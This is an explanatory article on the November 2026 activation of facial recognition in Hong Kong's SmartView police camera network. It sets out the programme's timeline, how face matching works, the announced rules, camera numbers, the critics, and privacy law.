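# Criticism of Hong Kong's SmartView facial recognition rollout in November 2026

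## What Hong Kong police switched on

SmartView is a Hong Kong Police Force programme, begun in 2024, that installs surveillance cameras in public places and connects cameras owned by other organisations to a single police system. On 16 November 2026 the police activated facial recognition in SmartView. This software turns the image of a face into numbers and scores its similarity to other faces. Officers can now enter a photograph and search recorded footage for that person, or have the system alert them when the person walks past a camera. The activation drew criticism over privacy, weak oversight of the police, wrong matches, the deterrence of protest, and its resemblance to surveillance in mainland China.

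Hong Kong is a Chinese city with its own police, courts and legislature. In 2020, a year after mass pro-democracy protests, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city that sets penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The city's legislature passed a further security ordinance in 2024, covering offences such as treason, sabotage, espionage and external interference.

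These national security laws are relevant to SmartView because the police give national security as a reason for the cameras. The Hong Kong Police Force's web page on the programme, *SmartView*, lists "Safeguarding National Security" first among four purposes, ahead of preventing crime, detecting crime and preserving public order. The force's leaflet on the scheme's 2024 phase, *Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Televisions (“CCTVs”) Installation Scheme*, lists only the other three.

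### From fifteen cameras to facial recognition

In February 2024 the Security Bureau, the government department responsible for policing, told lawmakers that police would test 15 sets of cameras the following month in Mong Kok, a crowded shopping district. Police would start installing another 600 sets in the middle of the year, and the system would automatically delete footage after 30 days. The plan did not mention face recognition, as Hong Kong Free Press noted in *Hong Kong police to install 15 sets of CCTV cameras* (2024), but Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, had declined to rule it out. By July Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, had told the South China Morning Post that the cameras would have it, which he called "a natural trend" (Ma, 2024, *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*).

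The intention was public more than two years before the activation, but the target date kept changing. In July 2025, Eric Leung, a senior superintendent, gave the end of that year as the target. Leung said many of the new cameras already had facial recognition functions and the force was waiting for its "backend", the computers and software behind the cameras, according to *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), by the public broadcaster RTHK. The newspaper The Standard reported that the force would start with a pilot, which would save investigators days of viewing recordings.

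By October 2025 officials had stopped giving a date for introducing facial recognition. At a Legislative Council security panel meeting, the lawmaker Benson Luk asked whether the expanding network would include it. Tang replied that police were still studying what resources they would need, which technology to use and in what order to proceed. SmartView then used AI for crowd control and reading number plates but could not recognise faces, though The Standard quoted Tang as saying that the technology would "inevitably be applied to people". *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, also gave no timeline. Anyone who objected that autumn was objecting to a plan, as police did not announce operating rules until a year later.

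Police did not activate facial recognition by the end of 2025. On 15 February 2026 Joe Chow, the new police commissioner, said on television that he hoped to have it that year or the next, depending on technical issues, the legal framework and public acceptance. RTHK reported in *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026) that Chow argued society had broadly opposed public cameras 20 or 30 years earlier, but times had changed. Cheng, in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year*, also said the date depended on legal and technical issues.

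Later that month the Security Bureau and the police asked lawmakers to fund a much larger network. Their paper, *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), proposes an AI "toolbox" for analysing footage and refers to the "early identification" of wanted persons and people involved in serious crime. It does not use the words "facial recognition". The police also proposed hiring a supplier directly, citing geopolitical risk and information security. TVB News reported in *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026) that the Finance Committee approved HK$4.06 billion (roughly US$520 million) in late March, after lawmakers raised concerns about the cost.

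On 5 November 2026 the police told reporters that facial recognition would start within the month. Shortly before the launch, Police Commissioner Chow announced the date, said the force could cope with disguises, and declined to publish technical details, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily), in *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). The police activated facial recognition on Monday 16 November.

### How a face becomes a score

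Chow has withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot check which software SmartView runs. But modern facial recognition systems mostly follow the same steps.

The software first searches a video frame for faces, then crops, rotates and resizes each one so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly standard positions. A neural network converts the resulting picture into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Engineers have trained the network on large collections of labelled photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose, and the list is useful only for comparison with other lists.

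A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

In a simplified example with three numbers instead of hundreds, a suspect's photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a face on camera gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A second passer-by gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.36. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, the system reports the first face and ignores the second.

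Somebody has to choose that threshold, and no setting eliminates both missed matches and false matches, in which the system pairs two different people. Lowering the threshold helps the system find the wanted person in more blurred or half-turned images, but it also produces more false matches. Raising it has the opposite effect. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, calls the score an estimate and not a confirmed identity in *Hong Kong Police Force* (2026), and adds that dark or grainy images raise error rates. Street cameras produce many such images at night.

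### Retrospective search and live alert

The police described two uses at the 5 November briefing. Most of what is known about that briefing comes from local newspapers. The anoni.net community compared their accounts in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026).

In a retrospective search, an officer enters a suspect's facial features and chooses which clips, cameras or hours to search. The system compares the suspect's face with those in the footage and lists where and when the suspect seems to appear. The search ends once the system has checked the selected footage. Officers used to do this work by eye, often after asking several departments in turn for their recordings.

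For a live alert, officers first enter a face, and the software then compares it with the faces of people who pass a chosen camera. It notifies officers when a score exceeds the threshold. In the police's example, relatives of a missing elderly person at high risk supply a recent photograph and authorise its use, and the system alerts officers as soon as the person comes into view. Nobody can know in advance how many faces the software will process, and nearly all of them will belong to people the police are not looking for.

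British guidelines require police to immediately and automatically delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watch list, according to the South China Morning Post's summary in *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. The Hong Kong police have instead announced a maximum storage period.

### Whether the software runs all the time

A same-day Agence France-Presse (AFP) dispatch, published on Noovo Info as *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026), reported that Hong Kong had deployed facial recognition across its whole camera network. At the briefing, however, a police superintendent said computing resources were too limited to activate the function on every camera, though the force could direct those resources to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis when needed.

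Press accounts conflict on whether facial recognition runs around the clock. Hong Kong Free Press reported that a senior superintendent said it would not. Two Chinese-language outlets, am730 and Sing Tao Headline, quoted the same officer as saying the system could run 24 hours a day. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports that Leung compared the technology to "thousands of eyes" that work 24 hours a day.

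The anoni.net community suggests that both versions could be true. Police may not routinely match faces on all cameras, but once an officer approves a use, matching on the selected cameras can run continuously. This is an inference, but it fits the remark about computing resources better than either version alone. If it is right, the activation made the function available across the network, and officers decide where it runs. Knowing how many cameras the computers can analyse at once and how long a single approval lasts would make the scale much clearer.

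### The announced rules

An officer ranked inspector or above must approve each use, as The Star also reported in *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). The police say they will use the function only to investigate crimes and to search for high-risk missing people. This wording does not exclude offences under the national security laws, since those are also crimes.

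Police gave more detail two days after the activation in a statement to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Zhao (2026) reported in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* that only a small number of trained officers may use the function, and that the force logs every operation and reviews the logs for compliance. Officers must assess whatever the system flags and use other investigative methods before they decide on further action, so a score above the threshold is not supposed to justify an arrest by itself.

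The police keep footage for no more than 31 days (some newspapers wrote 30), unless keeping it longer serves the public interest. They keep facial recognition data for up to 180 days. Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK described this data as records such as times and locations, while the trade publication ID Tech wrote that it also includes photographs of faces.

The data can be kept longer than the video. According to sources of the news site HK01, officers can use it to establish when, where and on which camera a person they searched for appeared, even after the system has deleted the footage. The police reasoned that the data takes up little space and that some cases concern events from six months or a year earlier. If that reasoning is meant to cover suspects whom nobody was looking for at the time, the software must extract faces from at least some footage before any search for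 them begins. If the data comes only from searches that an inspector has already approved, it covers far fewer people. The difference matters to the argument over retention, but the reports are compatible with either arrangement.

The police set all of these rules themselves and disclosed them through the press. The anoni.net community looked for a government press release on the briefing and found none. Critics dispute whether approval inside the force is enough.

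### How many cameras

On the day of the activation, AFP reported that more than 5,000 cameras had been installed since 2024. Two days later, Zhao wrote that police had deployed more than 10,000. The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of cameras.

According to the Legislative Council paper, by the end of the first phase in late 2025 the police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 belonging to other government departments and organisations. RTHK also gave the total of about 11,000 in February. The Standard describes the same phase as complete with "more than 10,000 cameras installed", which probably includes both groups and uses "installed" loosely. If so, adding the connected cameras to the 10,000 would count them twice. AFP's figure matches the police's own cameras alone. It may be somewhat out of date, since the government had already reported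 more than 4,500 in October 2025, in *District governance* (2025), and the second phase was due to begin in April 2026.

The police have fixed their own cameras to lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. The connected cameras belong to third parties, including government departments and the MTR Corporation, which runs the city's railways. Shopping malls are next, and the first could be connected by the end of 2026. According to ID Tech, a superintendent said officers can also use facial recognition on third-party feeds, so the larger total better indicates how widely it could be used.

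The government plans to add more than 20,000 cameras a year to reach about 60,000 by 2028, and about 6,500 more by 2031. The expansion involves both installing and connecting cameras, but the government has not said how many of the 60,000 fall into each group. A 2024 police leaflet put the density of Hong Kong's first 2,000 cameras at 1.8 per square kilometre, compared with 53.1 in Macao and 128.6 in Singapore. Over the same land area, 60,000 cameras would come to about 54 per square kilometre, close to the leaflet's figure for Macao.

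## Who objected, and what the news agencies reported

The clearest objection to facial recognition in SmartView came in October 2025, thirteen months before the activation, when it was still only planned. Eric Lai, a senior fellow at the Georgetown Center for Asian Law in Washington, told AFP he doubted that Hong Kong had the rules or independent oversight to stop police abusing the technology. Criticism of the activation itself is much harder to find. AFP named no critic of it in its dispatch of 16 November 2026, which outlets in several countries carried.

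### Two AFP dispatches

AFP published the earlier dispatch on 3 October 2025, the day Chris Tang discussed facial recognition with lawmakers. Lai is the only critic named in the version carried by the Jamaica Observer. AFP also reported that unnamed critics of similar technology in Britain believe it gives the government "unchecked power to invade privacy on a massive scale". It mentioned concerns about false matches leading to wrongful arrests, but did not say who held them or which country they concerned. It added that the European Union had banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and that Hong Kong's privacy watchdog had declined to say whether the planners had consulted it.

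None of this is in AFP's November dispatch as Noovo Info published it. The dispatch repeats Tang's remark from the year before that AI would naturally be applied to people, for example to follow a suspect. It also summarises the national security laws and quotes Police Commissioner Joe Chow. The only criticism, in the last sentence, is that China already uses AI on a large scale in its surveillance systems, which worries international human rights organisations and NGOs.

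In the French text, China's use of AI causes that worry. AFP named none of the organisations and did not report that any of them had commented on SmartView. A hurried reader could still take the sentence as criticism of the Hong Kong system, because it ends an article about Hong Kong and follows a paragraph on Beijing's tightening control of the city. Noovo encourages the same reading by illustrating the article with a 2020 photograph of a Chinese flag behind two surveillance cameras, outside the central government's offices in Hong Kong.

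AFP's account of the activation contained less criticism than its account of the plan. Speed may be part of the reason. Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026), a Swiss copy of the dispatch, went online at about 3 p.m. Hong Kong time on the day of the activation. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026), an English report with an AFP photograph, followed seven minutes later. The headlines and summaries of both present a police measure and mention no dispute. Noovo's copy appeared almost four hours after Blick's and still quoted no critic of SmartView. But subscribers can shorten agency copy, so AFP may have sent a longer text.

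Republication also makes criticism look more widespread than it is. *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*, an article on the 2025 plan in the trade publication Biometric Update, credits AFP with reporting that the watchdog refused to comment. A reader who saw this in both Biometric Update and the Jamaica Observer would be seeing the same AFP reporting twice.

### Named and unnamed critics

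One named writer, Cara Candelario, objected to the activation in a piece published on 22 November 2026 on the website of CaraComp, a face-comparison company. Candelario wrote of Chow's assurance that police would not abuse the tools: "That is a promise. It is not a rule." Candelario also wrote that Hong Kong has no law on how police may use AI and that the rules for handling a match are not public.

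The article is weak evidence of public opposition. CaraComp advertises its own software beside it, and most of Candelario's argument concerns a wrongful arrest in the United States. The claim about unpublished rules is also too broad, since police had told reporters on 5 November that an inspector must approve each use, though it is true of the score that counts as a match, which police keep secret.

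The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York-based organisation that campaigns against authoritarian governments, has criticised a separate Hong Kong project that uses drones with infrared cameras to catch people breaking smoking laws. In the thirteenth issue of its newsletter on AI and individual rights, HRF warned that adding facial recognition would help the authorities track protesters, journalists and critics from the air. HRF was writing about drones, but the same reasoning would apply to street cameras.

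Other reports attribute objections to groups without naming anyone. NDTV's *This City Is Expanding Its CCTV Network Despite Being Among Safest*, which draws on CNN's coverage of the 2024 camera plan, mentions critics who feared harm to privacy and freedom. *Hong Kong Plans 7,000 SmartView CCTV Cameras with Facial Recognition*, a security vendor's blog post from before the activation, includes three of the main arguments against SmartView. It says that "privacy advocates and civil-liberties groups" fear the cameras could deter speech and assembly, and that "some critics" draw the comparison with mainland China and call for a dedicated law.

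| Date | Critic | Where published | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Unnamed critics | NDTV, drawing on CNN | The 2024 camera plan |
| 3 October 2025 | Eric Lai, Georgetown Center for Asian Law | AFP, in the Jamaica Observer | The 2025 plan for SmartView |
| 3 October 2025 | Unnamed critics | AFP, in the Jamaica Observer | Facial recognition in Britain |
| Before the activation | Unnamed privacy advocates and civil-liberties groups | *Hong Kong Plans 7,000 SmartView CCTV Cameras with Facial Recognition* | The expansion of SmartView |
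| Issue 13, undated | Human Rights Foundation | HRF newsletter | Facial recognition on Hong Kong drones |
| 16 November 2026 | Unnamed rights organisations and NGOs | AFP, on Noovo Info | AI surveillance in China |
| 22 November 2026 | Cara Candelario, CaraComp | CaraComp website | The activation |

Calling the response to the activation "broad criticism" would therefore be misleading. The objections range from privacy to the resemblance to mainland China, but few identifiable people made them, and most of those people were discussing something other than the activation. Exile groups, social media users or other newspapers may well have published objections that AFP did not pick up. Even so, AFP's closing sentence is too weak a source for the claim that rights groups condemned the November activation.

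Lai said in 2025 that the city lacked clear rules on police use of AI. If that was right, activating SmartView did not supply them, so the criticism can still apply. But Lai was speaking before police activated the system and announced its operating rules in November 2026, and was not reacting to either.

### Who can still object in Hong Kong

Before 2020, people with questions about police surveillance had an obvious way to raise them in the legislature. In March 2020 Charles Mok, a pro-democracy lawmaker who represented the information technology sector, asked John Lee, then the security secretary, how many cameras the government had, where they were, how long departments kept the footage, and whether the cameras could follow people automatically or detect faces. The government did not keep such statistics, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *2000 new CCTV cameras not enough says Hong Kong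 police chief* (2024).

The opposition left the legislature soon afterwards, in November 2020, when 15 pro-democracy lawmakers resigned together after the government disqualified four of their colleagues. Beijing rewrote the electoral rules in 2021. Voters in geographical districts now choose 20 of the 90 seats, down from 35 of 70. A mostly pro-Beijing Election Committee fills 40, and professional and business sectors fill the other 30. Every candidate also needs the approval of a vetting committee. The committee relies on checks by the national security department of the police, so the police help decide who can run for the legislature, which funds and questions them.

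The opposition parties then closed. The Civic Party voted to dissolve in 2023, and the League of Social Democrats disbanded in June 2025, citing political pressure. Members of the Democratic Party, once the city's largest opposition party, voted to disband that December. Many civil society groups had already shut down. The Civil Human Rights Front, which organised the largest marches of 2019, disbanded in August 2021. Two months later, Amnesty International announced that it would close its Hong Kong offices because the national security law made it impossible to work freely.

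Lawmakers elected under the new rules have asked about SmartView. In October 2025 Benson Luk asked whether it would include facial recognition, and in early 2026 members raised concerns about the cost before approving the money. In a paper that February, the government asked the Legislative Council security panel for its views as well as its support. Lawmakers gave the budget and timetable some scrutiny, but the reported exchanges include nothing as searching as Mok's request for an inventory of the cameras and what they could do.

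On 20 October 2026 The Collective HK, a local news site, asked the owners of 16 shopping malls whether they would connect their cameras to SmartView and put up extra notices for visitors. Two groups said they had no further information and several did not reply, according to the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. The community also looked for a public response from the Privacy Commissioner to the police briefing of 5 November, but had found none by 8 November.

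People in Hong Kong have documented reasons to be careful about criticising the authorities. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), a statement of 29 June, argues that Beijing has restructured the city's government to answer to the Communist Party's leadership rather than to residents. Human Rights Watch reported that after a fire in Tai Po district in November 2025, a student and a YouTuber who had spoken out faced arrest for sedition, and the authorities suppressed criticism on social media. HRF lists the arrest of opposition candidates who organised an unofficial primary, the imprisonment of journalists for their reporting, and a 14-month sentence for a man who wore a T-shirt with a protest slogan.

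None of those cases involved criticism of cameras, so it is an inference that people who dislike facial recognition said nothing because they feared the same treatment. The inference is reasonable, because cases unrelated to surveillance can still deter people from speaking about it. But residents may also have said nothing because they were indifferent or approved. Others may have been willing to object but had no group through which to do it, since the organisations that once found speakers, wrote submissions and answered reporters' calls no longer exist.

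People outside the city can criticise the government more freely, but they still face some risk. The national security law covers acts committed abroad, and since 2023 Hong Kong police have offered HK$1 million rewards for information leading to the arrest of certain exiled activists. International organisations still criticise the government openly. On 25 November 2026, nine days after the activation, Human Rights Watch called on the government to stop suppressing peaceful criticism and to ensure accountability for the Tai Po fire, which killed 168 people.

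### Support, worry and the missing poll

A dispute at Laguna City, a private housing estate, suggests that facial recognition is not a forbidden subject in Hong Kong. On 13 November 2026, three days before the activation, the Privacy Commissioner's office began checking on its own initiative whether the estate's new face-scanning gates complied with the Privacy Ordinance. The gates may affect more than 8,000 households, according to the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026).

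According to the anoni.net community's summary of the local coverage, a district councillor had heard from both supporters and opponents, and some older residents there expected the gates to be more convenient than door cards. One resident told Sing Tao Headline that fear of a data leak was reason enough not to use them. Another thought a card was quicker, and a third planned to wait and see. The head of a housing managers' association said biometric checks were the coming trend, but that estates must obtain residents' consent and should offer an alternative.

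The gates belong to a property company, so a complaint about them does not challenge the police. Residents also face a practical choice at the gates every time they go home, whereas lamppost cameras film people without requiring them to do anything. Either difference could explain why coverage of the gates quoted residents and AFP's report on SmartView did not. Opinions at Laguna City varied, which is a reason not to assume that everyone in Hong Kong secretly opposes the police cameras. Some people will value a quicker search for a missing parent or a better chance of catching a burglar.

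In their reports on the activation, AFP and 星島日報 cited no opinion poll that could show how many people objected. Independent polling has become harder. The Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, for years the city's best-known pollster, suspended its self-funded surveys in February 2025 after national security police questioned its head.

In a television interview in February 2026, Chow gave a personal impression that the old opposition to cameras had passed. As evidence, Chow said that cameras now stand every few steps on the mainland and in many other places (RTHK, 2026). That shows how common cameras have become, but it does not measure what Hong Kong residents think of them. Residents who accept cameras may still object to software that can pick out one face.

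Chow also promised to tell the public before the technology came into use, so that officers and residents could adapt, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*. The police kept that promise by holding a briefing eleven days before the activation. But giving notice is less than asking for consent, and eleven days is a short time to organise an objection.

### The police chief's answer

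Chow gave the authorities' general defence on Saturday 14 November, at the end of a parade at the police college, according to the mainland news portal China.com. Chow argued that facial recognition protects good citizens and monitors people who try to commit crimes. AFP reported the first part of this argument as a "guarantee for law-abiding citizens". Chow's predecessor, Raymond Siu, had made a similar defence of the cameras in February 2024, saying that any law-abiding citizen would hope to see zero crime, Hong Kong Free Press reported.

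When asked about masks, Chow declined to give technical details, saying criminals could use them to avoid arrest. Secrecy is sensible for some details, but it leaves the public unable to judge how well the system works.

Chow acknowledged public concern about privacy. The commissioner said that the system absolutely must not be abused, that officers could not use it whenever they liked, and that it followed a principle of checks and balances (星島日報's *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026)).

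The weakness of Chow's argument is that the software has to scan good citizens to find criminals. Nearly everyone it scans during a live alert is someone Chow says it protects. These people benefit if it helps police catch an attacker, but they also bear any loss of privacy and any mistaken suspicion, and they have only the force's word that officers will follow the rules.

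## Privacy in public places

The police answer privacy complaints about SmartView by arguing that its cameras film places where anyone can already look. In a leaflet from the programme's first year, the Hong Kong Police Force promised that the cameras "will only capture public places". In February 2024, Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, rejected privacy concerns about them (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

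Facial recognition lets police do more than see people in public. They can pick out a particular person in a crowd and work out afterwards where that person went. A passer-by who sees a man leave a clinic does not learn who he is, but an officer who searches with his photograph can learn that he was there, where he had been an hour earlier and whether he also came the week before.

Ordinary cameras help police find out who was at a certain place, while facial recognition helps them trace a person's movements. The privacy objection is that police can now trace anyone whose photograph they have, and that the system may be recording people's movements before police search for them.

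Several people and outlets raised parts of this objection before the activation, more to request information than to call for the system to be switched off. In 2024 Normann Witzleb, a data protection scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said the authorities had not explained in detail how they would use facial recognition, Biometric Update reported. On 18 October 2026 Guancha, a mainland Chinese news site, commented that the important questions were who could call up the cameras in real time, what the software could recognise, and whether people knew that a camera in front of them was connected to the police. On 6 November the Hong Kong magazine Economic Digest wrote that police had not yet disclosed details of privacy protection, data use and supervision, according to the anoni.net community.

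### One day on camera

Suppose an office worker lives in a public housing estate. An estate camera films her leaving at 8 a.m., and ten minutes later a police camera on a lamppost films her walking to the station. At 6.30 p.m. she visits a doctor in a shopping mall whose cameras feed into SmartView. The estate camera is realistic. RTHK's *CCTV system has led to 840 arrests, say police* (2025) reported a plan to add public housing estates to the network, and a year later Secretary for Security Chris Tang said police had connected them, according to Metro HK. The first malls are due to follow.

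Neighbours, commuters and shoppers all saw her, so none of the three sightings is secret. But each of them saw her only once, and probably none knew about the other two sightings. To reconstruct her day from ordinary footage, an officer would have to guess where she went and when, obtain recordings from three owners and watch them. With facial recognition, the officer enters a photograph and gets a list of times and places. The list shows roughly where she lives, when she leaves home and that she may be seeing a doctor, and a month of such lists would show how often she makes these trips.

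Police could always learn this much by following someone, but following one person for a day takes several officers, so they could do it only to a few people. If the office worker were a burglar, most residents would want the police to have the list. The objection is therefore strongest for people the police have no reason to look for. How strong it is depends on who can end up on a list and what the system stores about everyone else.

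### What the law requires

Hong Kong's data protection law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, applies to both the government and companies. It covers information about a living person that someone could practicably use to identify them. It sets six data protection principles but exempts crime-fighting and security work from parts of them.

| Principle | What it requires | Exemption for crime and security |
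|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Collect only what a lawful purpose needs, by fair means, and tell people the purpose and who may receive the data | Only from the duty to tell people |
| 2. Retention | Keep data accurate, and no longer than the purpose needs | No |
| 3. Use | Obtain consent before using data for a new purpose | Yes |
| 4. Security | Protect data against loss and unauthorised access | No |
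| 5. Openness | Make policies and the kinds of data held known | No |
| 6. Access | Let people see and correct their data | Yes |

These exemptions, mainly in sections 57 and 58, apply only where following the principle would be likely to harm the security or crime-fighting purpose. They do not excuse excessive collection or needlessly long storage, so the police must be able to justify how much data they collect and how long they keep it, even in a murder investigation. For security data, though, the Chief Executive can certify that an exemption is needed and direct the Privacy Commissioner not to investigate.

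A court ruling from 2000 drew a distinction similar to the one between being seen and being identified. A photographer for *Eastweek* magazine photographed a woman in the street without her knowledge, and the magazine published the picture with mocking remarks about her clothes. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the magazine had not collected her personal data, because it neither knew nor cared who she was. In the majority's view, collecting personal data means compiling information about someone whom the collector has identified or wants to identify.

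A SmartView search for a named suspect clearly meets that test, but the people who walk past during the search are a harder case. The police could argue that they have no interest in identifying passers-by. A critic could answer that the software compares every face with the suspect's to find out whether it is the same person, and that stored facial features make later identification easy. The critic's argument seems stronger if the police keep the features than if they delete them at once.

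Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights separately prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy by the government and public authorities. Hong Kong courts generally ask whether a restriction on a right has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and strikes a fair balance. Catching criminals and finding missing people are plainly legitimate aims, so a legal challenge would probably depend on necessity and balance.

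In the English case *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the High Court held in 2019 that scanning passers-by on a public street interfered with their right to private life, even though the police almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. The court ruled the interference lawful, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2020. The case does not bind Hong Kong courts and concerned a different human rights law.

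### The Commissioner's guidance and the police account

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) published new advice on cameras on 27 October 2025. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Issues New Guidance and Leaflets* (2025) cites the spread of cameras across industries and government plans for drones as the reasons for the advice. *There's always someone watching!* (2025), a summary by the law firm Tanner De Witt, presents it mainly as advice to businesses.

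The advice nevertheless supports the privacy objection. PCPD's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025) requires "strong justification" for using facial recognition and tracking, since these are "not normally expected by the public". It links this requirement to the first data protection principle, under which organisations may collect only the data they need. It also advises organisations to consult the people affected where practicable, and not to use cameras permanently for a temporary problem.

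Guidance is not law, and police might be able to show the strong justification it calls for. Finding a confused elderly person before nightfall is a good reason to search for a face, but a weaker reason to keep data about other people for months. Relying on what the public expects also has a weakness. If the police announce facial recognition often enough, people will come to expect it, and the case for demanding a strong justification will look weaker even though the software is no less intrusive.

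Police said that their legal team and the Privacy Commissioner's office had assessed the connection of mall cameras and found it lawful, Hong Kong Free Press reported on 6 November 2026. According to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*, the broadcaster i-CABLE quoted an officer as saying the Commissioner had found "absolutely no problem, legally or in terms of regulation". The newspaper am730 reported that police had also asked an outside body to review the arrangement.

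This is an officer's secondhand account of advice about connecting the malls. It does not show that the Commissioner approved facial recognition or the plan to keep its data for 180 days. The mall connections and facial recognition are easy to confuse because police announced them at the same briefing.

The PCPD appears not to have confirmed the account. In 2025 it declined to say whether the planners had consulted it. The anoni.net community had found no statement from the office by 8 November, but it could not load the office's press release page and might have missed one. Ten days later the police told Zhao that their retention periods complied with the city's privacy laws, but this too was the police's own claim.

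The office may have advised the police in confidence, as regulators often do, and may have attached conditions that the officer left out. According to Biometric Update, police promised in June 2025 to have an independent privacy impact assessment, a study of how a system affects people's data, done before they connected railway cameras. The leaflet from the first phase mentions a similar study of the police's own cameras. Publishing those studies and the Commissioner's advice would let outsiders check whether anyone examined facial recognition and on what terms.

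### Whose data the police keep for 180 days

The police keep footage for about a month and facial recognition data for up to 180 days, but they have not explained whether the facial recognition data covers only the people officers search for or everyone who passes a camera. The anoni.net community found no answer in the coverage of the 5 November briefing. The police later repeated the 180-day limit in a statement to Zhao without saying whom it covers.

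If the data covers only people officers have searched for, it consists of search results. For example, if an inspector approves a search for a robbery suspect and the software finds the suspect on four cameras, the police keep those four records. The office worker from the housing estate appears in the data only if officers search for her or the software wrongly matches her to someone they searched for.

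If the software covers everyone, it extracts people's facial features as they pass and stores them with the time and place. An office worker seen three times a day would have 540 records after 180 days, even if nobody had ever suspected her of anything. The records might not include her name, but an officer with her photograph could find them all.

The police want to use the data in older cases, which suggests that the system stores the faces of people who are not yet suspects. Suppose someone commits a robbery on 1 June and police identify a suspect in October. The system deleted the June footage long ago, and if nobody searched for the suspect in June, there are no search results to consult. The data can help only if the system stored the suspect's face anyway. For an event a year old, 180 days is too short whether the system stores everyone's faces or only search results.

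The need for an inspector's approval and the shortage of computing power both suggest that the system does not extract everybody's features across the whole network. It might still keep the features of everyone who passes the cameras selected for a search or a live alert. The data would then include many bystanders, but only at certain places and times.

Storage space would not prevent the police from keeping everyone's data, even though they need far less. Facial recognition systems commonly represent a face as a list of 512 numbers, which takes up about two kilobytes. At one million sightings a day, 180 days of these lists would need about 370 gigabytes. By comparison, a single camera recording at two megabits per second produces about 670 gigabytes of video in 31 days. These figures are illustrative, and stored photographs would add to the storage needed, but they support the police's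 statement that the data takes up little space.

The strength of the privacy objection depends largely on whether police keep everyone's data or only search results. If police keep only search results, the objection is mainly to a brief scan of people's faces and to records about anyone the software matches wrongly. Many residents might accept that in return for finding criminals faster. If police keep everyone's data, they hold six months of movements for people they do not suspect, and an inspector's approval controls only who may look at the records. The police would then have to show that collecting and keeping all of it was necessary, and the exemptions for crime and security would not remove that duty.

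A resident could try to find out by asking the police for a copy of the data they hold. The anoni.net community notes that visitors can do so too. Police can refuse under section 58 if an answer would be likely to harm the detection of crime, and it is unclear whether facial recognition data is available on request. If police hold unnamed records of everyone, they might have to run the resident's photograph through the system to answer, which is the kind of search the resident was worried about.

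### Connected malls and optional notices

At least four malls had agreed to connect their cameras by early November, according to *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視* (森焱, 2026). Sources told the news site HK01 that the four were Olympian City, Tuen Mun Town Plaza, Kwai Chung Shopping Centre and Sierra Life. The first two belong to the developer Sino Group and the others to public housing bodies. Police Commissioner Joe Chow has said that malls do not have to join, The Standard reported.

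Police used to visit a mall and fill in paperwork to get a recording, but once the mall's cameras are connected to SmartView, they will be able to view it from their offices, according to Sing Tao Headline. The old procedure was slow, but it gave mall staff a chance to ask why police wanted the recording. Tang told reporters on 18 October that police might also need live feeds from high-crime places, and that it might not be necessary to tell visitors which cameras were connected, Guancha reported.

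The government must put up conspicuous notices near its own cameras, but a notice near a third-party camera is "at the discretion of the property owner", according to the Hong Kong Police Force. Someone walking from the street into a mall may therefore pass a camera with a SmartView sign and then one without, though both may send pictures to the same system. Even mainland China's rules require clear signs beside such equipment in public places.

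The police replied at the November briefing that malls already have signs saying they use CCTV. According to the anoni.net community's summary of Sing Tao Headline's report, the police consulted the Department of Justice and the PCPD and saw no need to require a SmartView sign under every camera, but would encourage malls to put up such signs.

Most visitors who see an ordinary CCTV sign would expect security guards to watch the screens and police to receive a recording after a theft, but fewer would expect police to search the footage remotely for a particular face. The first data protection principle requires organisations to take practicable steps to tell people what kinds of recipients may get their data. A mall is exempt if doing so would be likely to hinder the fight against crime, but the police put signs beside their own cameras, which suggests that signs do little harm. Adding a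 line to the existing sign at each entrance would tell visitors what they need to know without a notice under every camera.

The promise to film only public places is also less clear in malls. In the leaflet, it refers to cameras installed under the police scheme, whereas mall owners chose where to put their cameras for their own reasons. In the coverage that the anoni.net community reviewed, the police had not said by 8 November whether the promise covered connected mall cameras. They had not published a list of participating malls beyond the four named in the press either, so visitors who wanted to avoid these malls could not be sure which they were.

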